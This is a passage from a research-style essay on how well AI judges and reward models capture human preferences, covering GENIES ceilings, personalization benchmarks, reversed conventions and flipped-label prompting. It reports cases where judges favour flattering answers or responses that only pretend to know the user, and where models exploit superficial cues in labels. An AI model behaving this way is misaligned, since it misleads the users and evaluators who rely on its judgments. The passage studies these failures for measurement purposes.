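(Strictly speaking, 72.8% is not a target-tuned ceiling, because the language model itself was never fine-tuned. But it does show that the pairs contained information about users' choices that the zero-shot judge had failed to use. Giving the judge the list of criteria without the learned weights raised its accuracy only to 59.6%.)

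### Reading the result

The three measurements have to be read together:

| Judge's accuracy | Raters' consistency | Ceiling | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the ceiling | High | High | The defaults fit the task |
| Between 50% and the ceiling | High | High | Partly shared standard |
| Near 50% | High | High | Missing standard |
| Far below 50% | High | High | Reversed convention |
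| Near 50% | Low | Low | Noisy labels |
| Near 50% | High | Low | Task too hard for the model, or too few labels to train on |

Suppose the museum's judge scores 52% on 200 pairs, the curator repeats 92% of her choices, and a trained model reaches 88%. The curator clearly has a standard, and the model can apply it after training on enough examples. The judge most likely failed because the prompt didn't convey what she wanted. If the trained model scored only 55%, her standard might depend on something the model can't infer from the text, such as how the sign will look on the wall.

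If a judge scores near 50%, its reversals are worth checking again. A judge that reverses itself on most pairs has no firm preference between the drafts, while one that always makes the same choice and is right half the time has a firm preference unrelated to the curator's. More examples of what the curator likes may help in either case, but in the second they also have to overcome the judge's existing preference.

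The memory study falls in the partly shared row. The judge scored 58% and the trained model 73%, while the limit set by the raters' inconsistency is between 74% and 85%. The gap between the judge and the trained model is better established than the limit, which is estimated from 46 repeated pairs from at most ten people.

### The GENIES measures

The target-tuned ceiling comes from GENIES, a testbed that Clymer and colleagues published in 2023. They worried that reward models might one day have to judge work that people can't check. Since nobody could measure accuracy on such work directly, they tested reward models on other distribution shifts for which the right answers were available.

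They built 69 shifts. Most were large changes, such as from programming to history, from easy puzzles to hard ones, or from English to Spanish. The others tested for particular mistakes, such as favouring answers that flatter the user's opinions. For the final benchmark, they kept 15 varied shifts on which ordinary fine-tuning of LLaMA-30B had worked poorly.

Their two measures use three accuracies, all on the target task. $S$ is the accuracy after training on source data, $Z$ is the zero-shot accuracy, and $T$ is the accuracy after tuning on target data, which serves as the ceiling.

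$$\text{Elicitation} = \frac{S}{T} \qquad\qquad \text{Differential elicitation} = \frac{S-Z}{T}$$

Elicitation is meant to be the share of pairs the model judges correctly among those it is able to judge. Differential elicitation is the part of that share the source training added. To estimate $T$, Clymer and colleagues compared seven training methods on up to 650 target examples and took the best result. LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, performed best for 81% of targets.

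In one shift, the source data were Python programming problems and the target, wrong_arc, consisted of science exam questions with an instruction to give a wrong answer. The accuracies were $S = 0.424$, $Z = 0.184$ and $T = 0.952$, so

$$\frac{0.424}{0.952} \approx 0.45 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.424-0.184}{0.952} \approx 0.25$$

The trained model was still wrong on most pairs, despite a differential elicitation of 25%. Random guessing would have given an accuracy of 0.5, an elicitation of 53% and a differential elicitation of 33%. The formula counts every correct choice, including lucky ones, so when $Z$ is far below chance, any method that makes the model less confident raises the score. On one of the 15 benchmark shifts, where short answers win in the source data and long ones in the target, guessing has a differential elicitation of 52%. The raw accuracies should always accompany the ratios.

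A zero-shot check uses no source training, so the ratio to compute is $Z/T$, which is 19% in this example. That figure comes from the likelihood rule, not from a prompted judge.

### What can make the check misleading

A judge can score well overall and still fail a minority of users, as on the recipe site, and a small sample may not reveal it. If a group makes up a tenth of users, a random sample of 200 pairs will contain about 20 pairs from that group. That is enough to detect a judge that is wrong for the group 80% of the time, but not a milder failure.

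Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, found that a model can pass when raters are pooled but fail for one group of them. Their test checks whether a model can stand in for one human rater. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, swaps one for the model's label, and recalculates how well the three agree. The model passes if the increase in disagreement is reliably below 10%. On DICES-350, a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, four models passed when the raters formed a single pool. When Omar and colleagues ran the test separately for 13 demographic groups, three of the four failed for Latinx raters.

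The hidden division can also be between kinds of response. Under the standard instructions in the memory study, users preferred the answers with memories by 48% to 37% when Claude Opus 5 wrote both answers, but preferred the answers without memories by 60% to 31% when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote both.

**A cue in the target data can inflate the ceiling.** In the GENIES datasets on flattery, the correct answers correlated perfectly with particular prompts, so a trained model could score well without judging anything. Clymer and colleagues measured the ceiling on cleaned versions of those datasets. Such cues are common in preference data. An automated search in *UNMASK* (2026) found that apologetic refusals predicted the label every time they appeared in the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a popular benchmark.

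*DynaCF* (2026) tests whether a reward model relies on a superficial cue by rewriting the preferred response with the same content but neutral formatting, length or tone, and checking whether the model changes its choice. But the person may want the superficial feature itself. The reader who loved sun poems cared about a single word, and a curator may insist on short texts, which the museum can check by asking. In the memory study, headings and length had the most weight, but the choices alone can't show whether users wanted those features or something that tended to come with them.

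**Training can teach a new skill.** The ceiling is meant to show what the model could already judge if it knew the standard. But after fine-tuning, the small LLaMA-7B solved 99% of a set of ranking logic puzzles, and Clymer and colleagues suspected that it had learned a procedure just for those puzzles. In that case, the ceiling would be higher than the original model could reach with a clear statement of the task.

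Accuracy rises whether training teaches an ability or brings out an existing one, as Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out. They propose measuring how much information the model absorbs from the labels:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\ell_i - L_{\text{test}}\big)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the model's loss on example $i$ just before it trains on that example, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the finished model's average loss on new examples. A fifty-fifty guess has a loss of one bit. Suppose the finished model's loss is 0.1 bits. If the model guessed on the first ten pairs and then reached that loss, it absorbed 9 bits, compared with 270 if it guessed on the first 300. Ten pairs may be enough to indicate which of several familiar standards applies, but if it took hundreds, the model was more likely learning how to judge.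 Another sign of an existing ability is that very little of the model has to change. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap.

**The labels can be unreliable.** A small sample can be enough to test whether a model can replace human raters. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, ask for at least three raters and 50 to 100 examples, and Omar and colleagues found that about 100 items often suffice for their test. But these tests compare the model with the raters, so a model can pass more easily when the raters barely agree. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They recommend using their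 test only when agreement is at least 0.2.

Clymer and colleagues had an undergraduate check samples from seven of their datasets. For six, the student agreed with the labels at least 95% of the time. The seventh, change_my_view, involved predicting which of two comments on a Reddit debating forum had received more upvotes. There the student agreed with the labels on 14 of 23 pairs (61%), too few to rule out guessing. The labels may be noisy, since votes can depend on when a comment appeared. But the forum's members may also have consistent tastes that an outsider doesn't share, and the student's answers don't show which explanation is right. To find out, regular members of the forum would have to judge the same pairs, including some pairs twice.

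## Preferences that belong to one person

When a standard belongs to one person, other people's labels may not reflect it. A judge usually gets some evidence about the person, such as a description or their earlier writing, which the judge in the sun-poem task did not have. But the judge must still infer from it which option the person would prefer, and prompted judges have often been bad at this.

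### Matching a person's own headlines

*Test-Time Personalization* (Zhang and He, 2026) used the 30 authors with the longest records in LaMP-4, a collection of news articles and headlines grouped by author. For each article, the small model Qwen3-4B was given some of the author's earlier headlines and generated 30 candidates, from which a judge chose one. The paper rated each choice by its similarity to the author's actual headline, using ROUGE, a score for how many words and word sequences two texts share.

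The judge was also Qwen3-4B, prompted with a description of the author. It compared two candidates at a time in a knockout tournament of 29 comparisons per article. Its pairwise accuracy was 49.9%. The headlines it picked had an average ROUGE of 0.157, 1.3% better than random picking at 0.155. A separate reward model for each author, trained on that author's record, picked headlines that averaged 0.179, 15.5% better than random.

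Giving such a judge more candidates doesn't help. Zhang and He derive an approximation for the quality of the candidate that a judge picks from $N$:

$$U(N) \approx \mu + \rho\,\sigma\,c\sqrt{\ln N}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average quality of the candidates, $\sigma$ is how much their quality varies, $c$ is a constant, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true quality. If $\rho$ is zero, the judge ends up with an average candidate whether it chooses from 3 or 3,000. If $\rho$ is negative, extra candidates make the result worse. Even with a good judge, going from 30 candidates to 900 increases the gain by only 41%.

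Zhang and He also trained one reward model on all the authors together. On headlines, its average correlation with ROUGE was about 0.02, compared with 0.47 for the separate models, because it ranked the candidates in the wrong direction for 45% of the articles. But on product reviews, another of their tasks, the pooled model reached 0.46. Much of what made a candidate resemble one person's review was evidently common to all the reviewers.

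Training on one person's data is not automatically better, either. On product reviews, ordinary separate models reached only 0.16, well below the pooled model, and for a quarter of the users they gave almost every candidate the same score. The version that worked, which reached 0.76, also estimated its own uncertainty and gave less weight in training to examples it couldn't predict. It needed a long record too. With a quarter of each author's training data, its headline picks averaged 0.136, with half 0.141, and with all of it 0.179. (Random picks averaged about 0.128 in that experiment. The baseline varies between Zhang and He's experiments, so the same 0.179 is a gain of 15.5% in one and 39.3% in another.)

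The comparison favours the trained models over the prompted judge, because they learned from ROUGE scores and ROUGE was also the test, whereas the judge was asked to choose the headline that suited the author. Two headlines in the same voice can share very different numbers of words with the original, and in a text this short a few words change the score a lot. An author might also prefer one of the candidates to the headline they wrote. So the 49.9% shows that the judge couldn't predict word overlap, but it may still have recognised something of the author's style.

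A check with a stronger judge, which scored one headline at a time, gave mixed results. The judge's scores correlated only weakly with ROUGE (0.10), but it put the author's real headline among its top five out of 30 in 34.7% of cases, about twice the rate expected by chance. This could be because the judge recognised the author, or just because real headlines are better than generated ones.

### Pairs written to one user's criteria

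Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, wanted pairs in which both responses were good by ordinary standards but only one suited the user. They started from 2,830 questions about arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user and accompanied by about five criteria based on that user's stated needs. They then had Google's Gemini 3 Flash write one response that followed the criteria and one that avoided them.

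Five annotators then rated the responses from 1 to 5. On the users' criteria, the preferred responses averaged between 4.8 and 4.9 and the others between 1.4 and 1.5. On factuality, relevance and helpfulness, the preferred responses averaged 4.9 to 5.0 and the others 4.3 to 4.7. General quality is therefore only roughly equal, and the small difference favours the preferred responses.

Ma and colleagues tested 17 off-the-shelf judges and reward models without giving them any information about the user. The table gives the pairwise accuracy of five of them, and of Gemini 3 Flash when it also received the user's profile and criteria.

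| Judge | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.3% | 70.7% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 70.9% | 66.8% |
| InternLM2-7B reward model | 66.0% | 71.7% | 75.0% |
| InternLM2-1.8B reward model | 48.5% | 59.0% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash with profile and criteria | 97.8% | 99.1% | 98.6% |

The first five rows can't reflect skill at personalization, since these judges knew nothing about the users. Ma and colleagues attribute the scores above 50% to an overlap between personal criteria and common ideas of a good answer. One user, for example, wanted advice that covered communication with a supervisor. The preferred response suggested a structured conversation, while the other focused on technical details. A judge can get that pair right without knowing who asked. The difference in general quality probably helps as well.

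Wording seems to matter less. When another model rephrased all the responses, the average accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 percentage points.

The last row shows that the pairs are easy for a judge that has the criteria. Reward models that take written preferences as input are meant to close the gap between judging with and without them. A user's history is much harder to use. It may contain the right information, but the judge has to work out which part matters for the current question. Adding ten relevant items from the history to the prompt made the reward models less accurate. Ma and colleagues trained a separate model to turn the history into a list of likely criteria, which restored the lost accuracy and often improved on the scores without a profile.

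A model can also get the information by asking. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) had language models question simulated users about preferences the users hadn't mentioned. Success rates ranged from 32% to 98%, depending on the task, the topic and the number of hidden preferences. In one conversation, a user who avoided spicy food wanted restaurant tips for Mumbai. GPT-4o-mini learned of this preference with its third question, while Qwen2.5-7B, which first asked about regional dishes and festivals, needed five. These models are now old, and the simulated users answered every question truthfully. A judge that compares two finished responses often can't question the user.

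The benchmark has two weaknesses as evidence about real users. The users never chose between the responses, so the labels are correct only if people prefer whatever meets their criteria. High accuracy is also a poor guide to a reward model's usefulness in practice. Ma and colleagues had six reward models each pick the best of 16 new responses, and a judge with the users' criteria scored the picks. InternLM2-1.8B was the least accurate model in the table, but its picks scored second highest.

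### Replacing a rater's scores with other people's

Pan and colleagues' test on MultiPref showed that people can agree on the criteria and still apply them differently. In MultiPref, four people compare the same two responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and each gives an overall preference. Pan and colleagues applied their fixed rule first to one rater's scores and then to the average scores of the other three.

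Suppose raters score helpfulness with positive numbers favouring response A and negative numbers favouring B. One rater finds A slightly more helpful, a score of 0.5, and sees no other difference. The rule picks A because it is better on one criterion and worse on none. The other three raters score helpfulness at −1, −0.5 and 0.5, which averages −0.33. If they also see no other difference, the rule picks B.

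The error rate rose from 0.6% to 28.8%, or from 16 errors to 780, on the 2,707 comparisons where the rater had a clear overall preference and the rule produced a winner both times. Averaging wasn't the cause, because using a single other rater's scores produced a similar gap of 29.4 points on 2,175 comparisons. A few eccentric raters can't explain the rise either, because across all eligible comparisons, using each rater's own scores gave a lower error rate for 73 of the 80 raters and the same rate for the other seven.

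The 0.6% makes people look more predictable than they are, because the same person gave both the criterion scores and the overall verdict. Someone who already liked A may have scored it higher on everything. The dataset audit has no repeated judgments, so it can't separate lasting differences between people from passing moods and careless answers. In the memory study, participants changed 26% of even their strong preferences after three days. The tasks are too different to subtract that 26% from the 28.8%, but some of the 28.8% is probably inconsistency of this kind.

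Pan and colleagues also tried to learn how individual raters trade one criterion off against another. They took up to four earlier choices by each rater on pairs where the criteria conflicted, and kept only the weightings that fitted those choices. The rule could then decide 110 more comparisons. The rater had a clear overall preference in 106 of them, and the rule got 16 of those (15%) wrong. These predictions were useful but much less reliable than those on pairs that needed no trade-off, where the rule used no weightings and had an error rate of 0.7%.

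### When training does no better than prompting

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) found that training on human ratings did not help a judge that lacked a person's standard. The study used real chatbot conversations by 47 people. A language model extracted facts about each person, and annotators marked which facts were relevant to a new prompt. Five language models then answered the prompt with and without the relevant facts. Three annotators compared the two versions on a five-point scale, once for each fact. In 54.6% of cases, they rated the personalized version no better than the generic one.

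Three small reward models trained to predict these ratings reached a Spearman correlation of about 0.3 with the annotators, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. Three prompted judges did at least as well: Llama-3.3-70B at 0.38, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.36 and GPT-5.4 at 0.31. Two other prompted judges, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B, reached only 0.18 and 0.11.

**Noise** explains some of this. The annotators' ratings had a correlation of only 0.325 with one another. But that isn't the highest score a model can reach, because averaging several raters cancels some of the noise. If $k$ raters have an average correlation of $\bar r$, the standard estimate of the best possible correlation with their average is

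$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\bar r}{1+(k-1)\,\bar r}} = \sqrt{\frac{3 \times 0.325}{1 + 2 \times 0.325}} \approx 0.77$$

For a single rater it is $\sqrt{0.325}$, or 0.57. The formula is only approximate for rankings, but 0.3 is far below both values.

**A shortage of labels** is a better explanation. The reward models had at most 367 rated items to learn from, and these came from only 80 pairs of responses. The same three annotators had labelled 3,969 items for the earlier task of marking relevant facts, where training clearly beat prompting. Training raised Qwen3-4B's F1, which combines the share of relevant facts a model finds with the share of its choices that are correct, from 0.42 to 0.64. The best prompted model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 0.52. But the annotators also agreed more on relevance, so we can't attribute the difference to the number of labels alone.

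With so few items, the comparison between training and prompting is also imprecise. Even if all 367 had been independent test items, the margin of error around a correlation of 0.3 would be about 0.09. The best prompted judge's correlation is within that range.

The annotators judged responses on behalf of strangers, and the people whose conversations supplied the facts never rated the responses. At best, a reward model could learn what three outsiders thought would suit someone. The result is therefore little evidence of what the model could learn from the person's own choices, and Zhang and colleagues themselves suggest that the user should ideally be the judge.

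Training helped in the memory study, where participants judged answers to their own queries, but most of what the model learned was common to many users. The per-author headline models learned something specific to each author, but they learned it from a computed score, which has no human inconsistency. The most direct test would be to train a model on many choices by one person and test it on that person's later choices, but none of these experiments did this.

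### Responses that only look personal

A judge can seem to recognise what suits a person when it is really responding to a manner of writing. Even a description of the person doesn't fully prevent this. In one version of their check with a model that only pretended to know the user, Spohn and colleagues gave the judge a description of an invented person and asked how well each response was personalized for them. The normal responses averaged 0.81 and the pretending ones 1.78. (Spohn and colleagues describe the scale as running from 1 to 10 and don't explain how an average could be below 1.)

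Both ratings are very low, so even the pretending responses scored as poorly personalized. But only the order matters in a pairwise comparison, so a judge with these tendencies would usually pick the pretending response, even though it rated those responses lower for general quality (6.46 against 8.06). The effect was far larger when the judge had no description of the person to check against.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar bias toward visible personalization in several open-weight judges, which gave higher ratings to responses that mentioned a fact about the user. Some of these responses opened with a phrase like "Given your interest in machine learning" but were otherwise much the same as a generic answer. Human annotators rated responses with and without such a mention almost equally, with a difference of 0.03 points on the five-point scale. Claude Sonnet 4.6 erred in the opposite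 direction, rating responses with a mention 0.39 points lower. The models that mentioned facts about users most often in their own answers also tended to reward such mentions most as judges, although the study compared only five models.

The judges also marked too many facts as relevant. Each annotator marked about 20% of the facts as relevant to a prompt, while the models marked between 40% and 60%. Before training, Qwen3-4B treated a user's being "a creative individual" as relevant to a factual question about modes and scales in music. The models agreed with one another more than with people. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they averaged 0.60 with each other and 0.30 with the annotators. Agreement among several models that a response suits someone is therefore weak evidence that the person would agree.

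Spohn and colleagues avoided the problem by asking narrower questions. Their judge rated each response on ten traits, such as how persuasive or casual it was, and they reversed a random half of the scores so that neither end of a trait counted as better. The advantage of pretending disappeared, in line with their zero-reward theorem. Normal responses averaged 5.52 and pretending ones 5.42, both close to the neutral midpoint of 5.5.

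## Reversed conventions

Under a reversed convention, the preferred response is the one that ordinary standards would rate worse. For example, a language teacher may need a paragraph full of mistakes for her students to correct. A judge that applies ordinary standards picks the wrong response most of the time on such a task, whereas it might score near 50% on personal preferences unrelated to quality. Because the judge does worse than chance, the failure is easy to detect and sometimes easy to repair.

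### Asking for the bad answer

GENIES includes two tasks of this kind. The first, wrong_arc, pairs the science exam questions with an instruction to answer incorrectly. The second, unhelpful_alpaca, is named after Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests to a chatbot. The prompts in unhelpful_alpaca presumably ask for an unhelpful answer, since Clymer and colleagues count a response as correct only if it follows the instruction.

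They trained LLaMA-30B on unrelated material, with these results:

| Source data | Target task | Zero-shot | After training on the source | Target-tuned ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US history | unhelpful_alpaca | 13.8% | 12.4% | 100% |
| Python programming | wrong_arc | 18.4% | 42.4% | 95.2% |

The ceilings show that the model could tell the responses apart almost perfectly once it had labels from the task. The zero-shot scores are harder to interpret. The prompt stated the standard, at least in wrong_arc, so the model had the information but failed to follow it. However, these scores come from the likelihood rule, which compares how probable the responses are as text and doesn't ask the model which one follows the instruction better. LLaMA-30B, a model from 2023, assigned a higher probability to the correct science answer than to the incorrect one, even after an instruction to answer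 incorrectly.

### Flipping the verdicts

If a judge is right on 13.8% of pairs, reversing every verdict gives an accuracy of 86.2%. On wrong_arc, reversing the zero-shot judge's verdicts would give 81.6%. The judge could already separate the two kinds of response quite well, but it usually preferred the wrong kind.

A few labels are usually enough to tell whether a convention is reversed. Suppose someone labels five pairs from unhelpful_alpaca and flips the judge's verdicts if it gets most of them wrong. A judge with 13.8% accuracy gets three or more of the five right only about 2% of the time, so this procedure correctly flips its verdicts about 98% of the time. If a judge scores 50% because it lacks the standard, flipping its verdicts still leaves it at 50%.

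Training on programming raised the judge's accuracy on wrong_arc from 18.4% to 42.4%, but made the judge less useful if its verdicts can be reversed. Reversing them would give the trained judge an accuracy of 57.6%, compared with 81.6% for the untrained one. Using five labelled pairs to decide whether to reverse the trained judge's verdicts would also give the wrong answer 36% of the time.

Flipping also has the advantage of not changing the model, whereas training a model on harmful answers can affect its behaviour on unrelated tasks.

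But flipping a judge's ranking reverses all of its preferences, including those the user still wants. A teacher writing a multiple-choice question about the capital of Australia might want "Sydney" as one of the wrong options. A judge that favors true and sensible answers would rank "Canberra" first, "Sydney" second and "a teaspoon" last. Flipping this ranking correctly puts Sydney above Canberra, but it also puts the teaspoon above Sydney. GENIES mostly avoids this problem because most of its datasets pair a clearly suitable response with a clear violation.

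Flipping every verdict also works only if the reversal holds for all of the prompts. If half of the teacher's requests are for wrong options and half are for model answers, flipping corrects the verdicts for the first half but makes those for the second half incorrect.

A score far below 50% also does not prove that the convention is reversed. Another GENIES dataset, crt_1, is based on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Its preferred answers are the correct ones, as usual. LLaMA-30B scored 36.8% zero-shot and only 13.2% after training on pattern puzzles, against a ceiling of 100%. Flipping the model's judgments would raise its score on these pairs but would presumably lower it on puzzles without tempting wrong answers. Someone has to inspect the pairs to determine why the score is low.

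### Why ordinary training did not help

One might expect training on varied instructions to teach a reward model to follow instructions in general, including an instruction to answer incorrectly. Clymer and colleagues tested this with alpaca_mmlu, which mixes everyday requests from Alpaca with questions from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exams. They report the results on wrong_arc as differential elicitation, the gain over the zero-shot score as a share of the ceiling:

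| Method | Differential elicitation |
|---|---|
| LoRA fine-tuning | −0.09 |
| Mass Mean Shift | −0.08 |
| Contrast Consistent Search | 0.38 |
| Random guessing | 0.36 |

LoRA did worse than no training. Its score corresponds to about 10% accuracy, so the model chose the correct science answer, which was the wrong choice here, about nine times out of ten. Mass Mean Shift, which looks for a direction in the model's internal activity that separates good source responses from bad ones, did no better. Contrast Consistent Search uses no labels and looks for a direction that behaves like truth when the model is shown a statement followed by "yes" and by "no". It did only about as well as guessing, although its result looks good.

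The likely reason is that in ordinary instruction data, the response that follows the instruction is nearly always also the accurate and helpful one. A model that learns to reward accuracy therefore fits these data as well as one that learns to reward obedience, and their judgments differ only on a task like wrong_arc.

The trained and zero-shot judges also tended to make the same mistakes. On unhelpful_alpaca, they were wrong so often that they must both have been wrong on at least 74% of the pairs. Across all the GENIES shifts, not just the reversed ones, the LoRA-trained LLaMA-30B agreed with the likelihood rule, which picks the more expected response, on 70% of target pairs, but with the correct labels on only 66%. Two judges that were each right 66% of the time and made unrelated errors would agree on only 55% of pairs.

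This overlap is puzzling because a reward model has no built-in tendency to score expected text higher. Its scoring layer starts from random weights, and training it with every label reversed would produce a model with the opposite preferences. Clymer and colleagues checked several explanations.

Accuracy after source training correlated strongly with zero-shot accuracy (*r* = 0.7) but almost not at all with the ceiling (*r* below 0.07), which was close to 100% for most targets. These results count against the possibility that both judges succeed on the pairs the model is able to judge and fail on the rest.

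Another possibility is that the reward model learns to use likelihood as a cue. In the source data for the large shifts in subject or difficulty, the more expected response wins 78% of the time. If the model relies on this cue, sources in which it works better should lead to more shared mistakes, but the relationship was weak (*r* = 0.2). Clymer and colleagues then trained on datasets in which the more expected response usually loses. A model that relied on the cue should have learned to favour unexpected responses, and its accuracy on the targets should have become negatively correlated with zero-shot accuracy. Instead, the correlation disappeared. That counts against the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because many of these datasets were narrow and their winning responses often repeated the same words, which may have given the model an easier cue to learn.

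The remaining explanation is that training draws on features that were common in pretraining, such as a helpful or agreeable manner. These features also make a response more expected, so the trained and zero-shot judges agree. Clymer and colleagues describe their evidence for this as weak. It would explain the reversed tasks well, since a helpful manner loses on unhelpful_alpaca. Scale didn't remove the problem in the range they tested, from 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, and the two judges shared more mistakes as the models got larger.

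### Do prompted judges obey?

Pitis and colleagues ran the most direct test by telling judges to rate poor responses higher than good ones. GPT-4 Turbo mostly followed the instruction, but the small Llama 3 hardly did. So in 2024 at least one prompted judge could apply a stated reversal, which no one would have expected from the likelihood results.

Song, Zheng and Luo (2025), in *GRP*, asked judges which of two answers was worse instead of which was better, and treated the other answer as the winner. They used 350 pairs from JudgeBench, a benchmark in which one answer is objectively better, and counted a judge as right only if it chose correctly with the answers shown in both orders. Guessing would score 25%.

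| Judge | Asked for the better answer | Asked for the worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.7% | 66.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 57.1% | 59.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.0% | 66.0% |

The reversed question seems to have helped. Song and colleagues suggest that one clear flaw may be easier to find than a slight advantage, which fits Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gain on mathematics, from 60.7% to 76.8%.

This is weaker evidence of obedience than it looks, because the correct verdict was written the same way under both prompts. In the standard prompt, a judge that finds A better writes "A>B". In the reversed prompt, a judge that finds A worse writes "B>A". The better answer comes first in both cases, so a judge that overlooked the word "worse" and wrote its verdict in the usual way would still have given the right one. Both prompts also used the same standard, since the better answer won in each. A judge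 can be willing to point out the worse answer and still resist choosing it as the right response to a request.

There is more evidence on writing bad answers than on choosing them. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) collected 1,012 instructions in Chinese and English that go against what models learn in training, such as writing code without comments. One group asks for deliberately incorrect answers. On the 93 English instructions in that group, scores out of 100 covered almost the whole range:

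| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| o3-mini | 93.9 |
| Claude 4 Opus, with reasoning | 90.3 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 75.3 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 58.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, instruct version | 21.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.0 |

Reasoning clearly helps, as the two Qwen versions show, but it isn't sufficient, because GPT-OSS-120B also reasons before answering and still did poorly. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored zero here but 72 on code without comments, so its failure isn't a general inability to follow unusual instructions. By 2025, a stated reversal was easy for some models and nearly impossible for others. General strength was a poor predictor of success, since o3-mini beat GPT-5 by almost 19 points.

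The benchmark's own judge, which scores these answers, at first matched the verdicts of human experts 88% of the time. This rose to 98% after the developers picked the best model for each kind of instruction, explained the scoring in more detail and added a few examples. Because of those examples, the final judge was not zero-shot. The figures also cover all eight kinds of instruction, so accuracy on deliberately incorrect answers alone could be higher or lower. The judge also had a rubric for each question, which a weaker judge may not use properly. For example, the small model that Bagaria and colleagues tested seldom changed its verdict when they reversed the rubric.

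### Examples with flipped labels

A user can also convey a reversal by putting labelled examples in the prompt, but then the judge is no longer zero-shot. Researchers have mostly studied this with classification, not preference comparisons. They show a model several film reviews with the positive and negative labels swapped, then ask it to label another review.

In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models examples with flipped labels, using tasks with two possible labels and 16 examples of each. They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that had learned the swap should fall far below 50%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 dropped from 90.3% with correct examples to 22.5% with flipped ones, so it gave the flipped label 77.5% of the time. Small models barely changed their answers. Even the largest GPT-3 model, with about 175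 billion parameters, fell only to the level of guessing.

Instruction tuning made the swap harder for Google's PaLM models. The original versions went as low as 31%, but the instruction-tuned versions, called Flan-PaLM, never fell clearly below chance. (It doesn't always prevent a model from following flipped labels, since text-davinci-002 also belongs to a family of instruction-tuned models.)

When Wei and colleagues replaced the labels with meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar", large models lost little accuracy, and instruction tuning now helped. The smallest Flan-PaLM beat the PaLM model of the same size by 9.6 points. The model can evidently learn a new rule from examples, but the meaning it already attaches to "positive" and "negative" interferes. Symbol tuning, another technique from 2023, exploits this by fine-tuning a model on examples with arbitrary symbols for labels, so it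 has to infer what each symbol stands for.

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, returned to the question with eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters and up to eight examples. The conclusion was that small models can't flip their labels, and that such tasks call for symbol tuning or some other intervention beyond ordinary prompting. The main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, defined as

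$$P\big[\hat{y} = y^* \ \text{and}\ \hat{y} = \phi(y^*)\big]$$

where $\hat y$ is the model's answer, $y^*$ the true label and $\phi(y^*)$ the flipped one. But the flipped label is never the same as the true label, so no answer can match both. The rate would be zero for a model that ignored the examples and also for one that followed them perfectly.

The informative figure is how often the answers matched the flipped label. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the tasks about sentiment, hate speech and duplicate questions:

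| Dataset | Accuracy, no examples | Accuracy, 8 correct examples | Accuracy, 8 flipped examples | Answers matching the flipped label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 92.4% | 93.7% | 48.4% | 51.6% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 90.4% | 92.5% | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| ETHOS (hate speech) | 66.4% | 66.8% | 53.7% | 46.3% |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 40.6% | 78.4% | 71.6% | 28.4% |

On film reviews, about half of the answers followed the flipped labels. A model that had learned the swap would have followed them about 90% of the time, and a model that ignored the examples would have done so less than 10% of the time. Eight examples were therefore enough to stop the model from consistently using the usual labels, but not enough to make it consistently use the flipped ones. On QQP, the flipped examples raised accuracy by 31 points, so the model must have learned something from them other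 than the labels, perhaps how to use the answer format.

The failure is limited evidence that small models can't learn the swap. Krishna Kumar's prompt still included an instruction to classify the sentiment of the review, which the examples contradicted, so a model that followed the instruction wasn't clearly wrong. The effect was also still growing as flipped examples were added. One lowered scores on film reviews by 5 to 10 points and eight lowered them by more than 40, while Wei and colleagues used 32 examples in total. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) also reports that even models with little more than a billion parameters improved at giving flipped labels on tasks where the answer depends on the text in the prompt. An improvement needn't mean that most answers flipped, but it is hard to reconcile with a complete inability to learn the swap.

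A model can also follow the labels without learning any rule. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six small models eight examples that all had the same label, then tested them on items for which the other label was correct. Accuracy was at most 12%, compared with 51% to 86% when the examples had balanced labels. Qwen3-8B was right 42% of the time when seven of the eight examples were misleading, and never when all eight were. In a small Llama model, the middle layers represented the correct answer almost every time before later layers replaced it. These were base models. In one instruction-tuned model, a normal chat format reduced the accuracy gap to 18 points.

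This kind of copying might explain some of the results on film reviews, since a model that repeated labels at random from a balanced set of examples would also match the flipped label about half the time. Preference judgments carry a similar risk. If the teacher gives a judge eight pairs and the faulty paragraph always comes first, the judge may learn to pick the first response, so the examples should vary the winner's position.

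## Specialist standards

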